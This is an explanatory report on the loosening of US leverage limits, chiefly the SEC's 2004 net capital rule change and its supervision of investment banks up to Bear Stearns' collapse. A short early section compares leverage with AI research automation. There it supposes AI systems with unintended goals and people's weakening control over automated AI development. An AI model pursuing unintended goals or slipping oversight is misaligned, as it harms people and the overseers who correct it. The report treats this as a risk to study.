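# Loosening of US leverage limits, 2004 to 2026, and the comparison with limits on AI research automation

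## What a leverage limit does and the ways it can be loosened

A leverage limit caps how much a financial firm may borrow against its own capital, the money its owners have at stake. Banks and securities firms borrow most of what they lend and invest, so a small change in the limit can affect very large sums. Since 2004 US regulators have loosened two of these limits at the request of the firms subject to them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, amended its net capital rule for securities firms in 2004. The bank regulators adopted a stricter leverage requirement for the largest banks in 2014, suspended part of it in 2020 and cut it in 2025. Whether the 2004 change let investment banks borrow more is still disputed, as are the reasons for each loosening. Similar questions now arise about the newer limits that AI developers and governments have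 placed on using AI systems to develop new ones.

### Leverage on a small balance sheet

Leverage is a firm's total assets divided by its equity, and equity is what would remain for the owners if the firm sold everything and paid its debts. Two hypothetical firms, Thin and Thick, each have assets of 100. Thin has 3 of equity and 97 of debt, so its leverage is about 33 to 1. Thick has 8 of equity and 92 of debt, so its leverage is 12.5 to 1.

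If the assets earn 5 percent in a good year and lenders charge 4 percent, Thin collects 5, pays 3.88 in interest and keeps 1.12, a return of 37 percent on its owners' 3. Thick keeps more, 1.32, but that is a return of only 16.5 percent on its owners' 8. If the assets instead lose 3 percent of their value, Thin has no equity left, while Thick still has 5 and stays open. If they lose 5 percent, Thin's owners still lose only 3, and the lenders or whoever rescues them bear the remaining 2.

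The Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, gives an example in *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009). A firm has 100 of assets and 20 of equity, so its leverage is 5. If its assets fall 10 percent in value, it loses half its equity and its leverage rises to 9. If they gain 10 percent, its leverage falls to 3.7. Leverage therefore rises when asset prices fall, even if the firm borrows nothing more.

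The leverage multiple is a crude measure because it treats every asset as equally risky and misses exposure that a firm takes on through derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else) without borrowing. GAO also pointed out that a very risky asset bought with no debt can be more dangerous than a safe asset bought mostly with debt.

### Broker-dealers, holding companies and repurchase agreements

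A broker-dealer is a company that trades securities for customers and for itself. A large investment bank contains at least one, alongside other subsidiaries that may lend, trade derivatives or operate abroad. A holding company owns them all and reports their combined balance sheet. Different regulators supervise different parts of the group. In GAO's chart of a hypothetical group, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises the national bank, the SEC and others supervise the broker-dealer, and no one supervises a special financing entity. The SEC's net capital rule applies to the broker-dealer, which must hold enough liquid assets to wind down in an orderly way. A leverage figure for a whole investment bank normally describes the holding company, which people who argue about the 2004 change sometimes confuse with the broker-dealer.

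Much of the borrowing takes the form of repurchase agreements, or repos. The firm sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan with the bond as collateral, and the difference in price is the interest. The lender advances a little less than the bond is worth, and that gap is called the haircut. With a haircut of 2 percent, the firm can borrow 98 against a bond worth 100 and must supply the other 2 itself, so a firm that funded everything this way could reach leverage of 50 to 1. If lenders raise the haircut to 4 percent, the same 2 supports only 50 of bonds. The highest possible leverage is one divided by the haircut, so lenders in effect set a leverage limit, and they can tighten it overnight.

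Regulators also use the word "haircut" for a related deduction. When a broker-dealer computes its capital under the net capital rule, it reduces the market value of each security by a percentage, from almost zero for short-term Treasury bills to as much as half for volatile or hard-to-sell securities. The deduction leaves room for prices to fall while the firm sells its holdings.

### Forced sales and the case for a limit

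Suppose Thin has to stay at 33 to 1 because a rule or its lenders require it. If its assets fall 1 percent, it has 99 of assets and 2 of equity, or 49.5 to 1. To get back to 33 to 1, it must shrink to about 67 of assets, so it sells 32 and repays debt with the proceeds. Thick, after the same fall, sells 11.5. In general, if a firm with leverage L loses a fraction x of its assets, it must sell a fraction x(L − 1) of its original assets to restore its leverage. Conversely, a 1 percent rise lets Thin buy another 32 on credit. GAO reported that securities firms have historically behaved this way, with leverage that went up when prices rose and came down when they fell.

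If buyers are scarce, Thin's sales push down the price, and other firms that hold the same assets at market value record losses. Some of them then exceed their own limits and sell too. Repo lenders, whose collateral is now worth less, ask for more of it or raise their haircuts, and borrowers who cannot find the cash sell whatever they can. GAO found both mechanisms in research on the 2008 crisis. In the extreme case, the price falls below what the asset's future income would justify. A bank can also shrink by making fewer loans, which hurts businesses and households. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that $250 billion of mortgage losses at leveraged institutions would cut lending by about $1 trillion, though GAO advised caution with the figure.

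This leads to the main argument for a legal limit, the spillover argument. Thin's owners weigh a return of 37 percent in good years against the loss of their 3. They have no reason to count the losses that their forced sales cause at other firms, or the loans that others fail to get. Leverage that suits Thin can therefore be too high for the financial system, much as a factory that pays nothing for its smoke will produce too much of it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made a similar point in a speech published in June (Federal Reserve 2026), saying that banks need capital in proportion to both the risks of their own activities and the risks they pose to the US financial system.

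The argument depends on forced sales driving prices down, and GAO's evidence for that was mixed. The studies it reviewed were not definitive on how much such sales mattered in 2008. Mortgage securities may have dropped to their true worth after years of overvaluation, or buyers who couldn't tell good securities from bad ones may have marked down all of them. In GAO's interviews, officials at two securities firms and a credit rating agency, and staff at the SEC and the OCC, reported downward spirals in some mortgage and debt markets. Federal Reserve staff and officials at one bank thought the apparent spirals mostly came from the models that firms used to price assets nobody was selling. GAO noted that these explanations can all be partly true. They leave the size of the spillover uncertain, which makes the right level for a limit uncertain too.

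A limit can also do harm by pressing firms to shrink in a downturn. Minimum requirements do little to make banks build a cushion in good times, when capital is cheap to raise. When markets turned in the financial crisis, many institutions without a cushion came up against the minimums and were suddenly under pressure to shrink. Broker-dealers reduced their assets by nearly $785 billion in the last quarter of 2008 alone.

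### The plain leverage ratio and the risk-based requirement

In regulation, a leverage ratio is capital as a percentage of total exposure, so a higher ratio means less leverage. A minimum of 3 percent allows leverage of at most 33 to 1, and a lower minimum allows more. Some writers, including GAO, also use the term for the multiple of assets to equity. The capital that counts is usually Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, which is mainly common equity. American Banker's *Stability is the SLR proposal's goal* defines the supplementary leverage ratio as a requirement that banks with at least $250 billion in assets hold Tier 1 capital equal to 3 percent of their exposures on and off the balance sheet. The very largest groups face an additional, "enhanced" requirement.

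Under a risk-based capital requirement, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, adds up the results, and must hold capital equal to at least a set percentage of that total. The minimum in GAO's 2009 account was 8 percent, at least half of it Tier 1. Cash and Treasury securities have a weight of zero, while an ordinary corporate loan can have a weight of 100 percent. The interaction between this kind of rule and a leverage limit can be illustrated by a firm with assets of 100 that faces an 8 percent risk-based requirement and a 3 percent leverage ratio, with all capital treated as equity.

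| What the firm holds | Risk-weighted assets | Equity needed, risk-based requirement | Equity needed, leverage ratio | Which rule binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of Treasury bonds | 0 | 0 | 3 | Leverage ratio |
| 70 of Treasury bonds, 30 of loans | 30 | 2.4 | 3 | Leverage ratio |
| 50 of Treasury bonds, 50 of loans | 50 | 4 | 3 | Risk-based |
| 100 of corporate loans | 100 | 8 | 3 | Risk-based |

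The binding constraint is the requirement that demands the most capital, which is the one the firm would breach first as it grows. With these numbers, the two requirements demand equal capital at an average risk weight of 37.5 percent, where 8 percent of risk-weighted assets equals 3 percent of all assets. The leverage ratio binds below that average, and the risk-based requirement binds above it.

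A regulator can therefore loosen a limit without letting firms borrow more. If the leverage ratio requirement drops from 3 percent to 2, a firm full of corporate loans still needs 8 of equity per 100 of assets under the risk-based requirement, but a firm with 3 of equity and 100 of Treasury bonds can grow by half. A claim that a loosened rule let firms borrow more needs evidence that the rule was binding, or close to it, beforehand.

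Banks face both risk-based and leverage requirements because each covers a weakness in the other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Belts and Suspenders*. Without risk weights, a bank needs the same capital for a safe asset as for a risky one, so it has reason to prefer the risky one. But the weights can be wrong. Before 2008, banks held highly rated mortgage securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight, and the securities then suffered unexpectedly large losses. A leverage ratio does not depend on anyone's estimate of risk. When it binds, however, a bank must hold as much capital against a Treasury bond as against a risky loan, which makes Treasuries unattractive to hold. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements and Treasury Market Resiliency* adds that this disincentive largely disappears when the risk-based requirement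 binds instead. In the final rule that cut the enhanced requirement, the FDIC (2025), which insures bank deposits, and its fellow regulators wanted the leverage standard to be a backstop that seldom binds.

### Five ways to loosen a limit without repealing it

A regulator can let firms borrow more against the same capital without repealing the limit, as the two invented firms show.

1. Lower the number. If the leverage ratio goes from 3 percent to 2, Thin's 3 of equity supports 150 of assets instead of 100.

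2. Exclude some assets from the count. Suppose 40 of Thin's assets are Treasury bonds and the regulator leaves them out. Its exposure drops to 60 and the equity it needs drops to 1.8, while the rule still reads 3 percent. As the newsletter article FinRegRag's *Why Revising the Supplementary Leverage Ratio Keeps Coming Up* has it, this makes a leverage ratio more like a risk-based requirement, since the excluded asset now has a weight of zero.

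3. Let the firm measure its own risk. Suppose Thick holds only corporate loans and its own model puts their risk weight at 50 percent instead of 100. Its requirement falls from 8 to 4, with the same loans and the same rule. GAO found that before the crisis many institutions applied their models in ways that significantly underestimated certain exposures. The international standard-setters for banks have since put a floor under the models, as Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, recounts: a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets may not go below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. With that floor Thick would need 5.8.

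4. Apply the limit to one subsidiary only. A holding company raises 4 from shareholders, borrows another 4, and puts the whole 8 into its broker-dealer as equity. The broker-dealer, with 100 of assets, shows leverage of 12.5 to 1. The group as a whole has 100 of assets and 4 of equity, which is 25 to 1, and the broker-dealer's own accounts give no sign of it.

5. Grant temporary relief. From April 2020 through March 2021, regulators let banks leave Treasury securities and reserves (their deposits at the Federal Reserve) out of the supplementary leverage ratio. The old rule came back when the relief ran out.

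Regulators can combine these five ways of loosening a limit, as they did in 2020, when they excluded assets and set an end date. The five differ in how easily an outsider can spot them. Anyone can read a lower number in a rule, but a supervisor has to examine a firm's model to know what it leaves out. Borrowing at the parent company shows up only in the combined accounts. Any of the five may be the right way to fix a badly set rule. If the standard weight on some kind of loan is too high, using a model that lowers it corrects a mistake.

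### AI research automation as an amplifier

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing further AI systems. The reason for putting it next to leverage is that both amplify whatever else is happening. Leverage enlarges the gain on good assets and the loss on bad ones, and leaves a firm less time to react. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found two comparable effects in automated research: people understand and control the work less, and they have less time to respond to what it produces. The term in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is "risk catalyst", for something that could magnify or speed up the harm from AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. Benefits could come sooner as well, medical cures among them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

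Earlier writers have made related comparisons between finance and AI. The consultant Chris Ciappa, who blogs as coherencearchitect, likened advanced AI in general to "unregulated financial leverage" in *Superintelligence Isn't a Bomb*. Mehta matched six bank-safety mechanisms, not including the leverage ratio, with counterparts for the AI that developers use internally. Chan and colleagues mention the OCC as one model for outside supervision of AI developers. None of them compares leverage limits with limits on AI research automation, as this report does, though others may have.

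## The net capital rule and the SEC's decision of April 2004

The SEC adopted the modern net capital rule in 1975, after a crisis in the securities markets and in brokers' record-keeping between 1967 and 1970. An older version dated from 1944, but members of the New York Stock Exchange and some other exchanges had followed their exchange's capital rules instead. According to the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), which announced that year's change, the rule exists mainly to protect customers and other market participants when a broker-dealer fails. A firm that follows the rule should be able to wind down without a formal proceeding or money from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects the customers of failed brokers.

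### How the 1975 rule counts capital

To calculate its net capital, a firm starts with its equity, valuing its securities at current market prices. It subtracts whatever it could not quickly turn into cash, such as office equipment, unsecured debts owed to it, and securities with no ready market. Then it adds qualifying subordinated debt, which is borrowing from lenders who have agreed to be repaid after all other creditors. The result is tentative net capital. The firm deducts haircuts from this, for example 15 percent of the value of a stock portfolio or 6 percent of the value of a thirty-year Treasury bond, to get net capital.

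A hypothetical broker-dealer has $1,920 million of assets: $1,400 million in short-term Treasury bills, $300 million in loans to customers who bought securities on credit, $100 million in stocks, $100 million in thirty-year Treasury bonds and $20 million in miscellaneous illiquid assets. Its equity is $60 million, so its leverage is 32 to 1. The haircut on the bills is small enough to ignore here.

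| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Equity | 60 |
| Less illiquid assets | −20 |
| Plus qualifying subordinated debt | +20 |
| **Tentative net capital** | **60** |
| Less 15 percent of the stocks | −15 |
| Less 6 percent of the thirty-year bonds | −6 |
| **Net capital** | **39** |

In theory, any firm with net capital above zero could sell its liquid assets at a discount and repay everyone except the subordinated lenders. The SEC wanted a cushion above zero in case those sales went unusually badly, and to cover the cost of running the firm while it closed. It offered two ways to calculate the required cushion.

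### The basic test and the 1975 alternative method

Under the basic test, a firm's "aggregate indebtedness" may be at most 15 times its net capital. The 15-to-1 figure in later arguments comes from this limit. At 12 times, the firm must warn the SEC, which then watches it more closely, and the firm may not pay capital out to its owner.

Aggregate indebtedness is much narrower than total debt. It excludes subordinated debt, some other specified liabilities and, most importantly, debt backed by adequate collateral, including repos. Suppose the example firm owes 1,540 in repos and other secured loans, 20 in subordinated debt and 300 in unsecured debt. Only the 300 counts, so its ratio is 7.7 to 1. The firm passes without reaching the warning level, although its balance-sheet leverage is 32 to 1.

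The 1975 alternative method compares net capital with what customers owe the firm, not with the firm's own debts. These customer debts, which are mostly loans for buying securities, are called "aggregate debit items" in the rule. If the firm fails, those customers are expected to repay their loans, and net capital is meant to cover any shortfall in paying the customers the firm owes. The SEC first set the minimum at 4 percent of customer debits and lowered it to 2 percent in 1982, with a warning at 5 percent. The example firm needs 6 of net capital, or 15 to avoid the warning, and has 39.

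If this firm bought another 1,400 of Treasury bills and financed them entirely with repos, its leverage would reach 55 to 1, but neither ratio would change. Broker-dealers became much more leveraged under the rule. According to a 1980 SEC release, the industry's ratio of debt to equity rose from 7.45 to 1 in 1975 to 17.95 to 1 in 1979. GAO found an average leverage ratio of 27 to 1 at thirteen large broker-dealers in 1991.

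Most small broker-dealers used the basic test, because the alternative method required minimum capital of $250,000 and a detailed calculation of customer balances. The large ones chose the alternative method because it required less capital. They included the main broker-dealers of the five big independent investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. So by 2004, the 15-to-1 limit and the 12-to-1 warning had not applied to these firms for many years. Erik Sirri, then head of the SEC division that oversaw broker-dealers, argued in an April 2009 speech that the claim that the SEC had lifted a 12-to-1 cap on investment banks probably came from the 12-to-1 warning.

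Large firms also held far more net capital than the alternative method required. A 1987 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that sixteen diversified broker-dealers had average net capital of $408 million at the end of 1986, against an average requirement of $65 million. It attributed the excess to market pressure, since a firm with little capital would struggle to find trading partners. The 2 percent minimum was therefore unlikely to be the binding constraint on a large firm. Haircuts could still matter if trading partners expected a certain amount of net capital, because a smaller haircut would let the firm show that amount with less of its owners' money.

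### What pushed the SEC to act

One pressure came from the European Union, which in December 2002 adopted Directive 2002/87/EC, requiring supervision of financial groups as a whole from 2005. A group with its parent outside the EU could satisfy the directive if its home country supervised it in an "equivalent" way. In the United States, the Federal Reserve supervised commercial banking groups this way, but no agency supervised the parent companies of the independent investment banks. The SEC noted in a footnote to its release that these firms feared extra capital charges on their European subsidiaries or having to set up a separate holding company in the EU. It estimated that such a company would cost each firm $8 million a year.

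This explains why the investment banks wanted a group supervisor, but not why they should also get smaller haircuts, because the directive did not depend on how a broker-dealer in New York computed its capital. The SEC created two programs in 2004. One let an investment bank's parent accept SEC supervision with no change to haircuts, but the five large firms were not eligible because each owned some kind of bank. In the other, the consolidated supervised entity (CSE) program, the parent accepted supervision and its broker-dealer could use its own risk models. Both programs were voluntary, and the SEC could not supervise the parents without their consent, so lower haircuts also gave the firms a reason to sign up.

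The case for letting securities firms use their own risk models came from competition with banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes capital standards for international banks, and by this time those standards let banks calculate the risk of their trading positions with their own models. American securities firms competed with these banks but had to take fixed percentage haircuts. In 1997, the SEC had raised the idea of applying the Basel approach to broker-dealers. It also had some experience with models from a separate set of rules for dealers in privately negotiated derivatives, and it drew on those rules in 2004.

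The firms had been asking for this for years. The best-known request came from Henry Paulson, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs and later Treasury secretary, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on February 29, 2000. The committee's hearing list shows that it held the hearing in a conference room at the SEC's New York offices. This Modern World, a blog that reprinted part of the testimony in 2008, understandably but wrongly described it as testimony to the SEC. The SEC's notice of the hearing lists its chairman, Arthur Levitt, as a witness alongside Paulson and the heads of Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. The official record is the committee's *The structure of securities markets*, which also covers two later hearings that spring.

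In the reprinted passage, Paulson told the senators that Goldman and other global firms had "for many years" urged the SEC to reform the rule so that they could use capital more efficiently. He called it "the single most important factor in driving significant parts of our business offshore" and said that risk-based capital standards had to become the norm. He also acknowledged the SEC's condition that firms have sound risk management before using models. He did not mention leverage there or ask for any particular ratio. Using capital more efficiently does mean doing the same business with less of it, but This Modern World overstated his position in taking him to recommend that investment banks borrow "much, much more".

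The SEC wrote that the new method "responds to the firms' requests" to bring capital requirements closer to their own risk management. In October 2008 the New York Times, as quoted by This Modern World, reported that the five investment banks "led the charge" for the change. Commercial banks wanted it too. Six of the eleven broker-dealers that the SEC expected to apply belonged to groups that already had another regulator.

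### The 2004 models option

The SEC called the 2004 option an "alternative method of computing net capital", which can be confused with the alternative method of 1975. The 2004 option changed how an approved firm calculates its deductions but kept the requirement that net capital be at least 2 percent of customer debits.

An approved firm replaces haircuts with a calculation based on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a given period at a given level of confidence. The SEC set the period at ten business days and the confidence at 99 percent, so if the model is right, the portfolio will lose more than its VaR in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. The firm then multiplies the VaR by at least three and deducts the result from its capital. Every quarter it compares the model's predictions with actual trading losses, and too many misses raise the multiplier.

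For a stock portfolio worth $100 million, the old haircut is 15 percent, or $15 million. If the firm's model gives a VaR of $3 million, the new deduction is three times that, or $9 million, which is 40 percent less. The new deduction is smaller than the old one only if the VaR is below $5 million.

Ordinary stocks may well not get below it. The stock market's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns, is typically somewhere around 16 percent. If returns follow a bell curve, a portfolio that moves with the market then has a ten-day VaR of about 7.4 million, and its deduction is 22 million, worse than the haircut. The firm saves money on positions that hedge one another, and on positions whose recent history was calm. Here is the same $100 million in four versions, with invented VaR figures for the hedged stocks and the securities without a ready market:

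| $100 million of | Standard deduction | Ten-day VaR | Three times VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged stocks | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Stocks that follow the market, volatility 16 percent | 15 | 7.4 | 22 |
| The same stocks after a quiet spell, volatility 8 percent | 15 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Securities with no ready market | 100 | 3 | 9 |

The third row shows a weakness in the method. The stocks are the same, but the deduction has halved because the model uses price data from a calmer period. The SEC required at least one year of price history. A commenter objected that a single year might contain no market stress. The SEC kept the one-year minimum but required firms to consider the effects of stress when they built their models.

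The often-quoted 40 percent cut in haircuts comes from the cost-benefit section of the 2004 release, where the SEC repeated its earlier estimate that firms using the option would see their haircuts fall by about 40 percent on average. (The hedged portfolio above gives the same number by coincidence.) The SEC added that the eleven expected applicants could reduce their haircuts by about $13 billion in total, or roughly $1.2 billion each.

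The SEC assumed that firms would move the capital freed by the lower haircuts into businesses earning 0.2 percentage points more, for a benefit of $26 million a year. It estimated a larger saving, $40 million a year for five firms, from not having to set up European holding companies. This comparison depends heavily on the 0.2-point assumption. If the freed capital earned one percentage point more, the benefit would be $130 million a year.

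The SEC also said the benefit was hard to quantify. Firms typically held more capital than the rules required, so a lower requirement would not necessarily lead them to hold less. They might also change their positions once some became cheaper to hold, which would affect the estimate.

One benefit the SEC listed was that lower deductions should let a firm move capital out of the broker-dealer and into affiliates with higher returns. But in the same release it warned that a parent might move capital out of the broker-dealer to support a troubled affiliate, which could make the broker-dealer more likely to fail in volatile markets. Group supervision was supposed to let the SEC spot such problems early.

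### From the October 2003 proposal to the final rule

The SEC published its proposal in October 2003 and received 20 comment letters. Five came from broker-dealers or their parent companies, five from bank holding companies, six from representatives of the banking industry, one from a representative of the securities industry, two from individuals and one from another regulator. Most commenters supported the idea. One questioned the use of models if it would lower broker-dealers' capital, and some doubted that the SEC had the legal authority to adopt the proposal. The SEC had also asked for comments on its estimates of costs and benefits, including the 40 percent figure, but received none.

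The final rule differed from the proposal in a number of ways, most of them in the firms' favor.

| Provision | Proposal, October 2003 | Final rule, 2004 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of VaR models | Phased in over at least 18 months, in three groups of positions | All approved positions at once | Looser |
| Securities with no ready market | Generally no VaR models, full deduction | Models allowed if the SEC approves | Looser |
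| Scenario analysis, for positions that suit VaR poorly | Generally three times the worst ten-day loss, using five years of data | The worst ten-day loss, or a multiple that depends on liquidity, using four years | Looser |
| Extra charge for total derivatives exposure | On exposure above 15 percent of tentative net capital | On unsecured exposure above 50 percent | Looser |
| Counterparties needed to test credit models | 40 | 80 | Stricter |
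| Minimum capital | $1 billion tentative net capital, $500 million net capital | The same | None |
| Early warning | No $5 billion threshold | Firm must notify the SEC the same day if tentative net capital falls below $5 billion | Stricter |

The SEC dropped the phase-in after commenters called it a source of needless cost and inefficiency. The change for securities without a ready market was probably more important. The old rule gave no value to these securities, which a firm can't count on selling promptly at a known price. In the example above, a firm deducts 9 million instead of 100 million for the same holding.

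The commenters conceded that such securities might lack enough price history for accurate modeling. They argued that the SEC should let each firm try to show that its model captured the risks anyway, and the SEC agreed. The agency acknowledged that counting these securities and unsecured receivables would reduce the liquidity standards of a rule meant to ensure that a failing firm has assets it can sell quickly.

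The SEC rejected some of the industry's requests. Two commenters asked it to open the option to smaller broker-dealers within large groups, and it refused. It also refused to strictly limit the grounds on which it could withdraw a firm's permission to use models, though it listed the factors it would consider.

Several commenters also worried that the SEC might have to release information about their models. The SEC assured them that it could keep such material private under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. It wrote that without this protection firms might hesitate to apply, which would jeopardize the program. Confidentiality made commercial sense, but it prevented the firms' creditors and investors from checking the models that now determined how much capital the firms needed.

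### The $5 billion warning

The SEC added the $5 billion warning because its other changes to the proposal might allow smaller deductions. A firm that fell below $5 billion had to notify the SEC, which would then consider whether to act, but the firm was not automatically in breach. The SEC could also exempt a firm from the warning requirement.

The warning limited how much capital a parent could withdraw because it applied to tentative net capital, which a firm calculates before deductions for market risk, known as haircuts. Suppose a broker-dealer has tentative net capital of $6 billion and haircuts of $3 billion, leaving net capital of $3 billion, which satisfies its trading partners. If models cut the haircuts by 40 percent, to $1.8 billion, net capital rises to $4.2 billion. The parent would like to withdraw the extra $1.2 billion, but it can take only $1 billion before tentative net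 capital falls to the $5 billion warning line.

The SEC loosened this restraint in the same rule by letting a firm count securities without a ready market toward tentative net capital, once it had approved the firm's model for them. If the firm in the example holds $1 billion of these securities, its tentative net capital rises to $7 billion without new money, and the parent can now take out $2 billion before the warning applies.

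Only six broker-dealers had reported tentative net capital of at least $5 billion in September 2003. The SEC expected eleven applicants, partly because the new definition of tentative net capital would let some firms count assets they had been deducting.

### The open meeting

The five SEC commissioners took up the rule at a public meeting on April 28, 2004. Annette Nazareth, who headed the division responsible, and Michael Macchiaroli, one of her senior staff, told them that haircuts could fall by more than half without the $5 billion warning, but that with it the reduction would in effect be about 20 to 30 percent. Both figures differ from the 40 percent in the written release, an estimate that dated from the proposal. No one at the time could know which was closest, because that depended on what the firms chose to hold and how much capital their parents left in place.

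The staff also said that the firms themselves did not want their minimum capital to drop below $5 billion, because that might unsettle their customers. This was reassuring about the broker-dealers, but it also suggests that the warning may have added little to the restraint customers were already imposing.

Commissioner Paul Atkins said that monitoring the firms' models would be "a real management challenge" for the SEC. Commissioner Harvey Goldschmid pointed out that the rule would apply only to the biggest firms and that "if anything goes wrong, it's going to be an awfully big mess". The New York Times reported in 2008 that nervous laughter followed Goldschmid's remark, which is now the best known from the meeting.

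Goldschmid's remark is often quoted alone, which makes him sound more worried than he was. After Nazareth answered him, he praised the staff for "thinking this through carefully and working it through with skill". He mentioned their briefing book of more than 400 pages and their long discussions with him about the rule, and ended by congratulating them. All five commissioners voted for the change, which took effect on August 20, 2004.

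## The SEC's supervision of investment banks and its end, 2005 to 2010

In return for smaller deductions at its broker-dealer, an investment bank's parent company accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. Mary Schapiro (2010), who became the SEC's chairman after the crisis, described the terms to a House committee. The parent reported the entire group's activities and risks, let the SEC examine affiliates that had no other regulator, and calculated the group's capital every month under the Basel standards for banks. The SEC expected a risk-based capital ratio of at least 10 percent, the level at which the Federal Reserve considered a bank group "well capitalized". The parent had to notify the SEC if its ratio fell below 10 percent or seemed likely to.

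The SEC also set expectations for liquidity, a firm's ability to pay its debts as they fall due. Investment banks, unlike commercial banks, could not count on emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. Each parent company therefore had to be able to survive a year without new unsecured borrowing or the cash held in its regulated subsidiaries, since regulators would probably refuse to release that cash in a crisis. From April 2006 each firm had to keep $10 billion in cash and easily sold securities, except Bear Stearns, the smallest, which had to keep $5 billion. These minimums were set under agreements between the SEC and Britain's Financial Services Authority. The liquidity planning assumed that a firm could still borrow against good collateral.

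None of these terms limited leverage. A firm with leverage of 33 to 1 and no capital beyond its equity can meet a 10 percent risk-based ratio if its assets have an average risk weight of about 30 percent or less. Bear Stearns had leverage of about 33 to 1 shortly before it collapsed, and its risk-based ratio was above 10 percent the whole time.

### Five firms and a small staff

The five independent investment banks joined the SEC's supervision program over about a year, and by the end of September 2008 none was still an independent investment bank.

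| Firm | Joined | What happened in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | December 2004 | Agreed to a sale to Bank of America, announced September 15 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2005 | Federal Reserve approved its conversion to a bank holding company, September 21 |
| Lehman Brothers | 2005 | Announced that it would file for bankruptcy, September 15 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2005 | Federal Reserve approved its conversion to a bank holding company, September 21 |
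| Bear Stearns | November 2005 | Sold to JP Morgan, announced March 16 |

The SEC also let the broker-dealers of Citigroup and JP Morgan use the models option, but left supervision of those two groups to the Federal Reserve.

About 13 people monitored the five groups, in teams of three per firm, according to *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, a 2008 audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General. They mainly met regularly with the firms' staff and read the firms' filings. A separate inspection office had seven people and no head. In 2008, Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, asked Congress for money to increase the program's staff from about 25 to 40.

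The SEC approved four of the five firms before its examiners finished the inspections that were supposed to come first. The examiners found that Bear Stearns did not keep the working papers of its internal audits, and SEC staff agreed that they had to resolve this with Bear before approval. But the commissioners approved the firm before the examiners had sent the letter listing its deficiencies. The Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the program, believed that Bear had fixed the problem but never checked.

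In March 2007 Cox transferred the inspection of parent companies from the examiners' office to the division. The division did not pursue the issues the examiners had already raised, because it thought them immaterial and assumed the examiners would follow up. The examiners thought this was no longer their job. The auditors wrote that the division had not completed any inspections of its own by mid-September 2008. The division replied that it had conducted three and that two of the reports were in the last stages of review.

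The division had also let the firms' internal auditors report on risk controls, although the 2004 rule required outside auditors to do so. The Inspector General's office found nothing that gave the division the authority to make that change.

### The collapse of Bear Stearns

In the week of March 10, 2008, rumors spread that Bear Stearns was running out of cash. Lenders stopped renewing its loans, even short-term ones backed by securities worth more than the loans, and customers moved their balances to other firms. On Friday, March 14, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it emergency money through JP Morgan. The run continued, and Bear prepared to file for bankruptcy the following Monday. On Sunday JP Morgan agreed to buy it, with financing from the New York Fed.

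By Bear's own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, the firm met the SEC's capital and liquidity standards throughout that week. Its liquidity had risen from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times the required pool. That gave less protection than it seems to, because a firm that funds itself with repos can need very large sums overnight. A firm with a $21 billion pool and $100 billion in repos due the next day would have to find $25 billion that day if the lenders behind a quarter of them declined to renew. It would get its collateral back, but would have to sell it quickly to raise the remaining $4 billion.

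Senator Charles Grassley asked for the audit in April 2008. The Inspector General hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, as its expert and published the report in late September with many passages blacked out. The auditors wrote that they had not tried to determine why Bear Stearns collapsed and had no specific evidence that any of the failings they found had contributed. But they concluded that the program had failed in its stated mission of spotting weakness at a parent company and responding before it endangered the wider financial system.

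### Capital and liquidity

Cox had told the Senate that Bear Stearns was well capitalized and fell to a crisis of confidence. The auditors doubted that capital and confidence could be separated so clearly. In March 2008 one of Bear's recently issued ten-year bonds traded at a yield 4.6 percentage points above Treasuries, up from 3.62 points at issue. A firm that depends so heavily on borrowing can't pay such rates for long. Raising equity would have given lenders more protection against losses, but Bear raised none in 2007 or 2008. From November 2006 it moved toward borrowing against collateral, which was cheaper. The auditors took this as a sign that lenders no longer thought Bear had enough capital to justify large unsecured loans, whatever its Basel ratio.

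Under the Basel standards, supervisors are supposed to require more than the minimum capital from a firm whose risks call for it. Kyle found no evidence that the SEC had required or even informally pressed Bear to raise equity before March 2008. In his reading of the record, the staff acted as if they had no mandate to do so while Bear's capital ratio stayed above 10 percent.

Bear's own planners had been more cautious about liquidity than the SEC. From November 2006 they used a 60-day test that, unlike the SEC's one-year test, did not assume the firm could get new secured loans, and they tried to get lenders to commit to such loans in advance. Bear had therefore been preparing, though not well enough, for the danger that the SEC later described as unprecedented. Kyle added that a test that assumes secured loans is reasonable if a central bank will always lend against good collateral. The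 SEC's test was weak because it applied that assumption to investment banks, which had no such promise from the Federal Reserve.

### Mortgages, models and leverage

The SEC's staff knew before Bear Stearns joined that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits, but they did not make Bear reduce them. They also knew that the firm's risk managers were short-staffed, had lost key people at bad moments, and knew more about exotic derivatives than about mortgages, which were becoming the core of the business. The people who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders. Kyle concluded that a review of mortgage models should have taken place before the subprime crisis broke out in February 2007, but it was still unfinished when Bear collapsed.

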